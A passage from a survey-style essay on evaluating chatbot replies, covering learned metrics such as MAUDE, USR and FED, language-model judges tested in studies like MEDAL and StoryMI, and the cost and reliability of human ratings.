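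Three kinds of negative sample are the real reply with its words shuffled, dropped or repeated. The other three are intact sentences that belong somewhere else:

- a person's turn from another conversation
- a reply that a chatbot generated for another context
- a paraphrase of another reply, made by translating it into a second language and back

A paraphrase of the real reply also counts as a good example, so the network learns that a reply can be worded differently and still be good.

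Sinha and colleagues print the loss like this, where r̂ is a negative sample and E stands for the average over such samples:

L = −log(s(c, r)) − E[log(−s(c, r̂))]

The second logarithm can't be right, because the score s lies between 0 and 1, so −s is negative and has no real logarithm. The intended term must be log(1 − s(c, r̂)), as in the standard cross-entropy loss. Somebody probably misplaced the minus sign, which is easy to do because 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), where z is the network's output before the final function σ squeezes it into the range 0 to 1.

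With the corrected formula, a score of 0.9 for the real reply and 0.2 for a false one gives a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the false reply also scores 0.9, the loss is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. Unlike RUBER's margin loss, this loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of real replies towards 1 and those of false replies towards 0.

### What the negative samples teach

Sinha and colleagues also trained MAUDE with only word-level negatives and with only meaning-level negatives. Here are the average scores each version gave to different replies in PersonaChat conversations.

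| Reply | Word-level only | Meaning-level only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real reply | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Real reply, words dropped | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Real reply, words shuffled | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Real reply, words repeated | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Person's reply from another conversation | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot's reply to another context | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot's reply to this context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

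When trained only on word-level negatives, MAUDE could detect scrambled text, but it gave a reply from a different conversation a score of 0.97, almost the same as the real reply's. When trained only on meaning-level negatives, it could detect replies that didn't belong, but removing some words from a real reply lowered its score by just 0.06.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that training on both kinds of negatives gives the largest gaps overall. This is true in that the combined version doesn't completely miss any kind of false reply, but each specialised version was better on the kind it was trained on. For example, the gap between the real reply and one from another conversation was 0.40 with meaning-level negatives alone and 0.29 with both.

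With both kinds of negatives (the last row of the table), a chatbot's reply to the right context scored 0.60, slightly less than a person's reply to the wrong one, at 0.62. The three simpler networks that Sinha and colleagues trained for comparison gave the same order. The chatbot's replies may just have been bad, but the training data could also explain the result. Chatbot replies appeared only as negative examples, while human turns appeared as both positive and negative ones, so the networks could lower their loss by treating a machine-like style as a sign of falsehood, which a metric for comparing chatbots should not rely on.

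### MAUDE against human ratings

None of this shows that MAUDE agrees with people. To test that, Sinha and colleagues used existing conversations and ratings from *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), which reduced the risk of making choices that favoured their own metric. See and colleagues had built 28 versions of a chatbot for PersonaChat that differed in how much they repeated themselves, how specific they were, how closely they followed the other speaker and how many questions they asked. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns and then answered eight questions about the conversation. The researchers adjusted the answers statistically because some workers rate more generously than others.

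MAUDE scores single replies, so Sinha and colleagues averaged its scores over each conversation. They compared it with three other networks that they trained with the same loss and negatives. DistilBERT-NLI is MAUDE without the recurrent layer over turns. The other two, RUBER's unreferenced half and InferSent, use older recurrent encoders that lack BERT's pretraining. These are the Spearman correlations with the adjusted ratings.

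| Quality | MAUDE | DistilBERT-NLI | RUBER (unreferenced) | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.370 | 0.443 | 0.322 | 0.246 |
| Engagingness | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.204 | 0.091 |
| Humanness | 0.095 | 0.129 | 0.057 | −0.108 |
| Making sense | 0.208 | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.728 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.589 |
| Interestingness | 0.240 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.119 |
| Avoiding repetition | −0.035 | −0.039 | 0.093 | −0.118 |
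| Listening | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.061 | −0.086 |
| Mean | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.199 | 0.092 |

MAUDE has the highest mean, but its tiny lead over DistilBERT-NLI depends on Inquisitiveness. Without that quality, the means are 0.175 for MAUDE and 0.177 for DistilBERT-NLI. Sinha and colleagues attribute MAUDE's lead to Interestingness and Engagingness, where it also beat DistilBERT-NLI. On the unadjusted ratings from individual workers, MAUDE came first on six of the eight qualities.

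Inquisitiveness is an unusual quality for a metric to do well on. See and colleagues deliberately varied how often their chatbots asked questions, from almost never to nearly every turn, so a metric that simply scored replies with question marks higher would do well. A higher rating is also not always better, since the best was 3 out of 4 and 4 meant too many questions. People found the chatbot most engaging when about two thirds of its turns contained a question.

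MAUDE's scores had no relationship with human ratings for avoiding repetition, although See and colleagues found that repetition was the biggest problem in their basic chatbot's conversations. The worst kind was repeating something from an earlier turn. MAUDE's negative samples instead repeat words within a single reply, and Sinha and colleagues show a conversation in which MAUDE fails to detect a duplicated turn.

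A more basic limit of this test is that all four metrics in the table are unreferenced, as they had to be for live conversations. The comparison can show that one encoder is slightly better than another, but not that MAUDE is as good as a referenced metric. Farea and colleagues' claim that unreferenced metrics stay competitive with referenced ones therefore needs other evidence.

### Harder negative samples

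A random reply usually has a different topic from the context, so a network can recognise it as false by topic alone. Modern chatbots rarely go that far off topic. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) lists mistakes that are on topic but still wrong. In one example, a speaker asks what the other person will do on Monday and hears about a wedding anniversary yesterday. In another, a job applicant who is asked about salary replies as if he were the employer.

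Sai and colleagues tested metrics on misleading replies, which they paid annotators to write, that reuse words from the context but don't answer it. Their own metric, DEB, is a version of BERT that they trained further on more than 650 million Reddit exchanges and then on DailyDialog++, with random replies as the false examples. It told relevant replies from random ones 88% of the time, but from misleading ones only 67%. The accuracy of a larger version of RUBER's unreferenced half fell from 82% to 69% on the same comparisons.

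Training on more data of the same kind, from Reddit, raised BERT's accuracy on random replies from 73% to 84%, but on misleading ones only from 58% to 60%. With misleading replies included in its training, DEB reached 93% on those and 89% on random ones. But RUBER's enlarged half dropped to 64% on random replies when its only negative examples were misleading replies. As with MAUDE, a network learns to reject the kinds of false reply it was trained on.

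Paying people to write misleading replies loses some of the saving that made the method attractive, so Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham automated the work in two ways. The first blanks out parts of a relevant utterance and has a language model fill the gaps as if the utterance belonged to a different conversation. The second gives a language model keywords from the right context together with the wrong conversation. When the question was how long it took to get a license, the model produced "We will bring our license and documents."

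They trained the same BERT-based network with each kind of negative example and compared its scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies to DailyDialog contexts. The first column below gives the network's accuracy at telling relevant replies from misleading ones written by people, and the second gives the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human ratings.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy | Correlation |
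|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.8% | 0.296 |
| Words swapped by fixed rules | 77.2% | 0.324 |
| Gaps filled by a language model | 87.5% | 0.338 |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 0.348 |
| Built from keywords and related words | 87.0% | 0.382 |

The negatives built from keywords gave the best agreement with human ratings, better than those written by people. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham suggest that people find it hard to imitate chatbots' mistakes. The methods also rank differently in the two columns, so a network's accuracy at spotting false replies does not reliably predict how well it will agree with human ratings.

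This experiment includes some of the comparisons missing for MAUDE. On the same 1,500 replies, the referenced metrics BLEU-2 and BERTScore had correlations of 0.046 and 0.208, and the full RUBER had 0.253. Even the network trained on random negatives did better than all three.

Researchers still train metrics this way. *DRE* (2025) describes small evaluators that learn from good and misleading replies and are then used alongside large language models. Its new data for two collections of conversations include five good and five misleading replies per context, and annotators judged more than 98% of a sample of 1,200 to be suitable. MTDEval learns from the judgments of several language models instead, so it doesn't need manufactured false replies. Running all of those models for every score would be too expensive, according to *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple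 LLM Judges*, so one small network learns to reproduce their combined judgment.

### Combining several signals in USR

A reply's quality depends on more than whether it could be the real one. In USR, Mehri and Eskenazi also measured how likely the reply's wording is. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, reads the context and the reply with one of the reply's words hidden, and estimates the probability of the hidden word. It does this for each word in turn, and USR adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Ungrammatical or unnatural replies contain many unlikely words, so they get low totals.

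The other signal is the probability that a reply is real instead of random. USR calculates it twice, once from the whole context and once from only a fact the chatbot was supposed to use. USR uses these signals to estimate five qualities, such as whether a reply is interesting or maintains the context, and a regression combines them into an overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi call USR unsupervised, but only the signals are. They fitted the regression to human ratings from the same collection they used to test the metric.

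Mehri and Eskenazi's test is more informative than MAUDE's because it includes metrics that use reference answers. They used 300 replies from Topical-Chat, where people discuss facts they have read, and 240 from PersonaChat. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with ratings of overall quality.

| Metric | Reference | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | Yes | 0.286 | 0.112 |
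| BERTScore | Yes | 0.323 | 0.169 |
| METEOR | Yes | 0.337 | 0.253 |
| Likelihood of the wording | No | 0.309 | 0.080 |
| Real or random, from the context | No | 0.325 | 0.481 |
| USR | No | 0.419 | 0.469 |

On PersonaChat the unreferenced metrics do much better than the referenced ones, almost entirely because of the real-or-random signal, which does slightly better alone than as part of USR. On Topical-Chat neither signal alone beats METEOR, but USR does by combining them. Its lead is smaller with Pearson's correlation, at 0.422 against 0.391. The test gave the referenced metrics only one reference, so it doesn't show how they would have done with five.

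USR also ranked the systems perfectly on both collections, but it had only five to rank on one and four on the other. One of the systems in each collection was a person, whose replies averaged 4.8 out of 5, and the four chatbots on Topical-Chat were a single network with different settings. Mehri and Eskenazi themselves advise against using USR to claim that one method is better than another. They are particularly concerned about chatbots that choose replies with a network like USR's, since these would tend to pick the replies that USR scores highly.

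### Scoring by the next remark in FED

FED doesn't need negative samples at all. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, start from the observation that people often reveal what they think of a reply in what they say next. DialoGPT is a chatbot that its developers trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. FED calculates how likely DialoGPT would be to respond to a reply with certain praise or complaints:

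score = Σ D(c + r, pᵢ) − Σ D(c + r, nᵢ)

Here c + r is the context followed by the reply, the pᵢ are positive remarks, the nᵢ are negative ones, and D is the logarithm of the probability of a remark. If, after one reply, D is −10 for "Wow! Very interesting." and −13 for "That's really boring.", the score for interestingness is −10 − (−13) = 3. Swapping the two values would give −3.

Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive and one to four negative remarks for each of 18 qualities and adjusted them slightly using ten conversations. They then tested FED on 124 conversations in which people had talked to one of two chatbots or to another person. For overall quality, FED's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.209 for single replies and 0.443 for whole conversations. The single-reply figure comes from the version of DialoGPT they had used when adjusting the remarks, and it was between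 0.09 and 0.12 with three other versions.

FED measured some qualities much better than others. That same version had a correlation of 0.408 for whether a reply was interesting, but only 0.152 for whether it was relevant and 0.116 for whether the chatbot was consistent over a conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi blame the training data. Reddit users often tell each other that something is interesting or boring, but in a forum with many participants they seldom point out that someone has contradicted an earlier remark.

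Complaints correlate better with ratings than praise does. In *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) tested FED's remarks one at a time with a different chatbot, BlenderBot. The negative remarks had an average correlation of 0.39 with the ratings, and the positive ones 0.24. The best remark for single replies was "Not really relevant here", at 0.48, while "Wow! That's really cool!" had a correlation of only 0.04. This makes sense, since people complain about irrelevant replies but rarely compliment someone for a relevant one.

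De Bruyn and colleagues built a metric, FULL, from five of the complaints and report correlations of 0.51 for replies and 0.69 for conversations. These figures are probably too high, because De Bruyn and colleagues chose both the language model and the five complaints by their correlations with the same ratings they used to test FULL.

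## The case for language models as judges

FED uses a language model to score a reply indirectly, by measuring how probable certain remarks are after it. Newer models follow written instructions, so a developer can describe a good reply and ask for a rating. This kind of judge needs no reference answer and no training on rated replies or negative samples.

### What goes into the prompt

The prompt contains the conversation, the reply to rate, and a rubric that lists the qualities to look for and explains the scale. Here is an invented example about the suggestion to see a movie.

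> Rate the reply below from 1 to 5. A 5 fits the conversation and sounds natural. A 3 makes sense but is dull or only loosely related. A 1 doesn't fit at all. Explain your rating in one sentence, then give the number.
>
> Conversation: One friend asks what the other wants to do tonight. The other suggests seeing a movie.
>
> Reply to rate: "Nah, let's do something active."

A judge might produce this:

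> The reply turns down the movie but offers an alternative, so it fits, although it doesn't name an activity. Score: 4

A program then reads the number at the end. To rate something else, such as politeness, the developer only has to change the rubric.

Rubrics for language-model judges are often long. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had judges read a whole conversation, mark any of eight faults in the chatbot's turns, and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. The prompt has rules for when to mark each fault and when not to. For example, a cold response to someone in distress counts as a lack of empathy, but a neutral response that suits the situation does not. The judge also writes a one-sentence comment on every fault it marks, so a developer can check its reasons.

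### Reasoning, averaging and choosing

In the example, the explanation comes before the score. A language model writes each piece of text based on what came before, so an explanation can only affect the score if it comes first. Reasoning models take this further and write a long chain of working before they answer.

It is unclear whether more reasoning makes a language model a better judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small language models on marking answers as right or wrong, once with room for a word or two and once with room for thousands of words. Short verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 models on mathematics, but reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general questions, and it raised one model's accuracy on a set of questions about pronouns from 71% to 95%. The prompts included the right answer, however, so the task was quite different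 from rating a chat.

Laddha and colleagues also had small models rate 80 conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with extra training in reasoning, came first with a Spearman correlation of 0.57, and Phi-4 itself came ninth with 0.21. These results favour reasoning, although the correlations were with the scores of two much larger language models, not with human ratings.

A judge may also give the same conversation different scores on different runs. Over five runs, GPT-4.1's overall ratings in MEDAL had a standard deviation of 0.27 points. Averaging five independent runs would reduce that to 0.27/√5 = 0.12. It would not remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as rating long replies too highly. For that, a developer can average over different judges, which helps to the extent that they make different errors:

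variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Here σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, k is the number of judges, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, using seven judges reduces the variance to 0.57σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ².

Srun, Rastin and colleagues (2026), in *MILE-RefHumEval*, tested voting among seven models on 80 questions, each with two answers to compare. Agreement with the human verdict averaged 55% for a single judge and rose to 60% when four judges voted together and 64% when all seven did. Laddha and colleagues found that a vote among three models added only 0.06 percentage points when the best single judges were already near 90%. Srun and colleagues measured their gain against the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

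Showing judges each other's responses did not help in either study. When Srun and colleagues had the seven models respond in turn, accuracy ranged from 54% to 61%, depending on the order. The gap between 61% and 64% is only two of the 80 questions, but a method whose accuracy depends on the order of the models is hard to rely on.

A judge can pick the better of two replies instead of scoring each separately, which avoids having to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. On about 1,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, the seven models' joint choice matched the majority of three human annotators 79% of the time. A judge may favour whichever option comes first. When Mendonça and colleagues used a judge to compare two versions of a conversation, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the judge picked the same version both times. Choosing between two replies also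 can't show that both are bad, and it requires two replies to the same context, which a live conversation doesn't normally provide.

### One judge for many kinds of conversation

MAUDE learned from one collection of small talk and gives each reply a single score. Large language models are trained on text about almost every subject, so the same judge can rate small talk, technical help or counselling. Its rubric can include as many qualities as the developer cares about. The judge can also read a whole conversation at once, which should help it detect contradictions and repetition across turns. FED and MAUDE were bad at detecting these.

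Language model judges are also fast. In MEDAL, GPT-4.1 checked each of 35,927 conversations for eight faults. Mendonça and colleagues estimated that a person would need about four hours to check 100 conversations. At that rate, one person would have needed more than 1,400 hours to check them all.

On older data, language models rate replies clearly better than earlier metrics do. Srun and colleagues gave their seven judges 360 replies from Topical-Chat, with the same questions and scales that Mehri and Eskenazi's human raters had used. The judges' average rating for overall quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.612 with the human ratings. On 300 replies from the same collection, USR had reached 0.419 and the best metric that used reference answers had reached 0.337.

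Srun and colleagues also compare their 0.612 with 0.588 for G-Eval, an earlier judge based on GPT-4. But 0.588 is G-Eval's average correlation across four separate qualities, such as coherence, rather than its correlation for overall quality. The same average for the seven judges is 0.746, so they lead G-Eval by more than Srun and colleagues suggest. However, the human ratings have been public since 2020, and some of the judges may have been trained on them.

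### Long meetings and large differences

The closest agreement with people comes from a test in *MultiTalk* (September 2026). Each speech chatbot played one participant in recorded conversations among several people, which were in English or Chinese and averaged 33 minutes. A program inserted the chatbot's words into the transcript, and a judge rated them for qualities such as relevance, keeping track of who had said what, and handling disagreement.

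People rated 100 of these transcripts, 20 for each of five chatbots. The human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the final scores from one judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.85 with those from the other, Qwen3.5-27B. Correlations for individual groups of qualities ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. These correlations are high for long conversations with several speakers, and neither model is especially large. The judges scored transcripts, so their scores don't cover how quickly a chatbot responded or whether it interrupted people.

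Part of the explanation may be that the chatbots differed so much. Suppose that the true quality of replies has variance V, and that the judge and the human rater each add independent errors with variance E. The expected correlation between them is then:

r = V / (V + E)

With E = 1, the correlation is 0.90 if V is 9, 0.50 if V is 1, and 0.20 if V is 0.25. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but its errors easily obscure small differences in quality.

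Two of the five chatbots in MultiTalk averaged less than 1 point out of 100 on the Chinese conversations, while the two best averaged 16. A judge doesn't need to make fine distinctions to see that a chatbot has failed almost completely. The result is good evidence that judges can tell working systems from broken ones, even in half-hour conversations, but weaker evidence that they could rank five good ones. According to *DRE*, language models are moderately good at recognising misleading replies but have trouble telling several good replies apart.

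### How closely people agree with each other

In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) studied chatbots that play an assigned character. They took 20 conversations, each with three replies. One reply came from the original human speaker, one from a basic chatbot, and one from LAPDOG, a chatbot that looks up short stories to flesh out its character. Two people and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated all 60 replies from 1 to 5.

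The language-model judges and the human raters ranked the three sources of replies in the same order. The human raters gave the human replies an average of 3.85, the basic chatbot 2.83 and LAPDOG 2.45, and the judges gave them 4.08, 2.60 and 2.40. The difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant.

For single replies, the correlations between people and judges were only moderate, although Zhang and Traum call them very high. They calculated Pearson correlations separately for each source of replies and then averaged them. Between a person and a judge, these averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.43. BLEU did much worse, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.02 with the two people's ratings. The correlations within each source are lower than they would be over all 60 replies, because they exclude the large difference between human and chatbot replies.

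The human raters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.44 with each other, so o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as another person would have. If the raters share a view of quality and each adds independent errors, even a judge that matched the shared view perfectly would have an expected correlation of √0.44 ≈ 0.66 with one rater. So 0.43 should be compared with a maximum of about 0.66, not 1.

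However, each correlation is based on only 20 replies, and those between a person and a judge range from 0.07 to 0.73. Zhang and Traum found no significant differences among these correlations, but a test on 20 replies could easily miss real differences.

### Qualities that judges miss

Judges did much worse on simulated therapy. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six language models generate conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of the conversations, 20 from each model, on six qualities. Two language models, GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano, used the same rubric to rate them. The table gives the Pearson correlations between each judge's ratings and the experts' ratings.

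| Quality | GLM-5 | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Psychological depth | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Adherence to the counselling method | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Empathy | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures for depth (0.33) and progress (0.36). Meng and colleagues suggest that these two qualities are easier to observe because the text shows whether a conversation moves forward or stays superficial. They recommend using judges to screen large numbers of conversations and leaving empathy and naturalness to human experts.

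The result for empathy may be weaker evidence against the judges than it looks. The experts gave the conversations from two of the six models average empathy scores of 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, and the judges gave another model's conversations 4.90 and 4.98. If almost every conversation gets a 5, the scores hardly vary, so the correlation will be low even if the judge is right.

Adherence is a clearer failure. The experts agreed closely on it, with a kappa of 0.79, so unreliable human ratings can't explain correlations of 0.17 and 0.11. To judge adherence, a rater must know the method, which favours reflecting the client's words back over asking questions, and notice whether the therapist follows it. GPT-5-Nano gave all the models similarly high marks, while the experts' ratings varied more.

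GPT-5-Nano had also generated some of the conversations, so Meng and colleagues checked whether it favoured its own. It gave them an average score of 4.45, while GLM-5 gave them 4.69. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence against favouritism, but GLM-5 may give higher scores in general. GPT-5-Nano scored its own conversations 0.14 points above Phi-4's, whereas GLM-5 scored them 0.09 points below. These gaps are small, but GPT-5-Nano may still slightly favour its own conversations.

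Agreement can also be weak in ordinary conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.5's scores had correlations of about 0.35 with human judgments on DailyDialog. With only 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be negligible or fairly good. The project used a judge's scores as a training reward but excluded the speaker's intention and style because the judge agreed poorly with people on both.

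### Twelve judges in six languages

MEDAL is a larger test, with 600 conversations and 9,000 human assessments. Mendonça and colleagues wanted conversations with recent chatbots in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, without translating them from English. They gave a language model a short scene, a character, a mood and a country, and had it play the user. In one scene, a Python programmer has dropped something and is annoyed. A second model checked each of the user's turns and sent it back for rewriting if it didn't sound like a person.

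Eight open chatbots, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, then talked with these simulated users. Each chatbot went through 400 scenes in six languages with each of two models playing the user, which produced 38,400 conversations. GPT-4.1 removed about 6% of them, mostly because the simulated user had started behaving like the chatbot. It checked the rest for the eight faults and rated their overall quality.

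GPT-4.1 gave the top score to more than 80% of the conversations in every language except German, where the figure was 70%. Because a random sample would have contained few faults, Mendonça and colleagues chose 100 conversations in each language, balancing the kinds of fault, the overall scores and the chatbots. Ten annotators trained in linguistics or computational linguistics assessed them, two for each language except German and Spanish, which had one each. Each assessed 100 conversations on the eight faults and overall quality, making 9,000 assessments in total. The annotators also rated how human the simulated users seemed, and 98% of the conversations got at least 4 out of 5, even counting only the lower rating where there were two.

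Mendonça and colleagues then had 12 language models judge the same 600 conversations. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the models' overall ratings and the annotators'.

| Judges | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.282 | 0.404 |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash | 0.356 | 0.420 |
| Kimi-K2 and K2-Thinking | 0.411 | 0.464 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.453 | 0.475 |
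| GPT-5, two settings | 0.458 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3, two versions | 0.421 | 0.397 |

Reasoning models were not consistently better at overall ratings, although the paper concludes that they "consistently outperform" the others. GPT-5 did no better with reasoning, and Qwen3 did slightly worse. The two largest gains also come from pairs of models that differ in more than reasoning. Gemini 2.5, for instance, is newer than Gemini 2.0. Reasoning may still help judges find faults. Mendonça and colleagues report that it mostly led judges to miss fewer faults, except among OpenAI's models.

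The best correlation, 0.475, is about half the highest in MultiTalk, but the human annotators often disagreed with each other. In the four languages with two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was between 0.26 and 0.47 for overall quality. Alpha and Spearman's correlation are different measures, but no judge could have come close to a correlation of 1 with human ratings this inconsistent.

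Finding specific faults was harder for the judges. Their accuracy was often above 85%, but this says little when most conversations don't have the fault in question. Suppose that 40 of 600 conversations lack empathy, and a judge marks 20 conversations, 12 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, because it is right about nearly all the others, yet it has missed 28 of the 40. Mendonça and colleagues therefore also used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of marked conversations that really have the fault, with recall, the share of faulty conversations that the judge marks:

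F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, precision is 12/20 = 0.6, recall is 12/40 = 0.3, and F1 is 0.4. In MEDAL, even the best judges scored below 0.4 on empathy and common sense. They came much closer to the annotators on false facts, unintelligible text and repetition, but the annotators did significantly better than the best judge on every fault except unintelligible text.

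A lack of common sense can be hard to spot because the reply may be fluent, friendly and on topic. In one French conversation, the user had spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot suggested removing it with a spatula or a bread knife. An annotator marked this as a lack of common sense and gave the conversation a score of 3. To notice the problem, a judge has to picture someone following the advice.

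Human disagreement doesn't explain this weakness. The annotators agreed more on common sense (alphas from 0.42 to 0.66) than on repetition (0.28 to 0.40), but the judges were better at detecting repetition. Disagreement may explain some of the judges' apparent mistakes on relevance, where the annotators' alphas were between 0.26 and 0.45. The paper's abstract lists relevance as a third weak spot, but the discussion of the results singles out only empathy and common sense.

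Mendonça and colleagues' test could make judges look either better or worse than they are. GPT-4.1 helped choose the conversations, so faults it can't detect are probably rarer in the test than in real use. This may be one reason GPT-4.1 missed fewer faults than the other judges. On the other hand, the simulated users were cooperative and seldom complained. Real users are more likely to object when a chatbot says something foolish, and a judge that reads the whole conversation can use the complaint as a clue.

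## Whether references and ratings can be collected for live conversations

A language-model judge needs only the transcript to score a live conversation. Other metrics need "human reference scores", which Farea and colleagues called practically impossible to produce for live conversations. Their claim is much truer of reference replies than of ratings.

### Why live contexts have no references

A test set such as DailyDialog's is a fixed list of contexts, so people can write references for it once and researchers can reuse them for years. The contexts in live conversations aren't fixed, because each one includes the chatbot's earlier replies. If a change to the chatbot alters its first reply, every later context in that conversation is new.

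Suppose a user asks what to do tonight. The old version of a chatbot suggests a movie, the user asks which one, and a person writes the reference "The film about Turing looks great." If the new version suggests bowling instead and the user asks where, the reference about the film can't be used to score the chatbot's next reply.

Suppose a chatbot speaks ten times in each of 1,000 live conversations. A referenced metric then needs a new reference for each of the 10,000 contexts. After the next change to the chatbot, new conversations will need another 10,000, except for a few opening turns where users start with the same words. Gupta and colleagues got much better results with five references than with one, but five per context would require 50,000 each time. Even then, Mehri and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough references to cover all the acceptable replies.

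People could still write the references afterwards, from the transcripts. Crowd workers wrote nearly 27,000 for Gupta and colleagues, so collecting 10,000 is possible, at least once. Writing them would take about 167 hours at one minute each. But one person could judge all 1,000 conversations in 40 hours at the checking speed that Mendonça and colleagues estimated. Unless people could write a reference in under 15 seconds, judging the conversations directly would be quicker, and then the developer wouldn't need the metric.

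Language models can write references much faster than people can, as they did for Chang and colleagues. A developer could have a model answer every turn of a live conversation and compare the chatbot's replies with the model's. The developer would then be judging the chatbot against another program's replies, mistakes included, rather than a person's.

### Paying for ratings

People can rate any conversation that has taken place, including a live one. Lowe and colleagues described how they collected ADEM's training data, and Lowe later described what went wrong. The data came from recorded Twitter conversations, but these accounts give a good idea of the work involved in collecting ratings.

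ADEM's developers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first round, workers read part of a Twitter conversation (the context) and wrote the next turn, which produced about 2,000 replies. ADEM learned from these and from about 1,000 replies from each of three programs, while the references came from the original conversations. In the second round, each worker rated four replies to each of 50 contexts. ADEM's 4,104 rated replies come from 1,026 contexts.

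Lowe and colleagues collected only one rating for most replies, to get as many rated replies as possible for their money. All the raters also scored replies to the same five contexts, which made it possible to measure their agreement. A worker who finished the survey gave 200 ratings, about 5% of the dataset's total, so one person with unusual taste could noticeably affect what ADEM learned.

Lowe and colleagues removed every worker who failed an attention test or whose agreement with the others was below a kappa of 0.2. The remaining workers had a median kappa of 0.63. This overstates how well ordinary crowd workers agree, because the workers who disagreed most had been removed.

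Collecting several ratings per reply would have reduced the noise. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we treat the kappa of 0.63 as a correlation, collecting three ratings per reply would raise reliability from 0.63 to 0.84. But the same number of ratings would cover only 1,368 replies instead of 4,104.

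How much workers agreed also depended on the question. In a pilot survey, they hardly agreed on how specific a reply was, with a kappa of 0.12. When they were asked how common the reply was instead, kappa rose to 0.31. For how much background knowledge a conversation required, kappa was only 0.05. Lowe and colleagues finally asked only for an overall score, so the data can't show why a worker disliked a reply.

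In a post on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers look back on their own papers, Lowe reports that workers wrote the shortest replies that would pass, although the instructions had asked for longer ones. Lowe believes that a small group wrote most of them as fast as they could, despite the attention tests. He blames the low pay and the lack of a bonus for longer replies, not the workers. This bias towards short replies later affected ADEM's scores.

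Lowe and colleagues also couldn't share the data. McGill University's ethics board required them to tell workers that their data would become public, but they forgot. Anyone who wanted to retrain ADEM therefore had to pay for new ratings. One more sentence in the consent form would have prevented this. Most of these problems were avoidable, but avoiding them costs money, and the dataset was already small.

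### Raters who disagree

Mehri and colleagues note that the same person may give different scores depending on their mood. Paying raters more doesn't prevent this. The team that won the third Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university chatbots that talk with users of its Alexa assistant, noticed this variation and tried to correct for it.

Trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowd workers do, but they are expensive and hard to recruit. Some conversations still need expert raters, because a crowd worker can judge whether small talk is pleasant but not whether a chatbot has followed a counselling method or given the right advice about a computer.

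No good public figures exist for what a rating costs today. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis for investors, estimates annualized revenue at $2 billion for Mercor in June 2026 and $1.5 billion for Scale AI. Both companies sell human work on AI training data, which includes much more than rating conversations, so these estimates show only that AI developers still spend heavily on human judgment.

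Statistical methods can correct for raters who are always generous or always harsh. Suppose one worker gives chatbots A and C a 4 each, while another gives B a 3 and C a 2. A's raw score is higher than B's, but the scores for C show that the second worker is harsher. The first worker rated A the same as C, while the second rated B one point above C, so B is probably better than A. Bayesian calibration uses all the ratings to estimate each worker's generosity and each chatbot's quality together.

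This correction can change which metric looks best. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, MAUDE came first on six of the eight qualities with the workers' original ratings but on only two with the calibrated ones, even though the conversations and workers were the same. The calibrated ratings were averages over many workers, so the correction may not explain the whole change.

### Votes from the public

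Users give a lot of feedback for free. Mehri and colleagues mention DialogRPT, a metric trained on Reddit users' upvotes and replies. Upvotes are hard to interpret, though, because people also upvote jokes and opinions they agree with.

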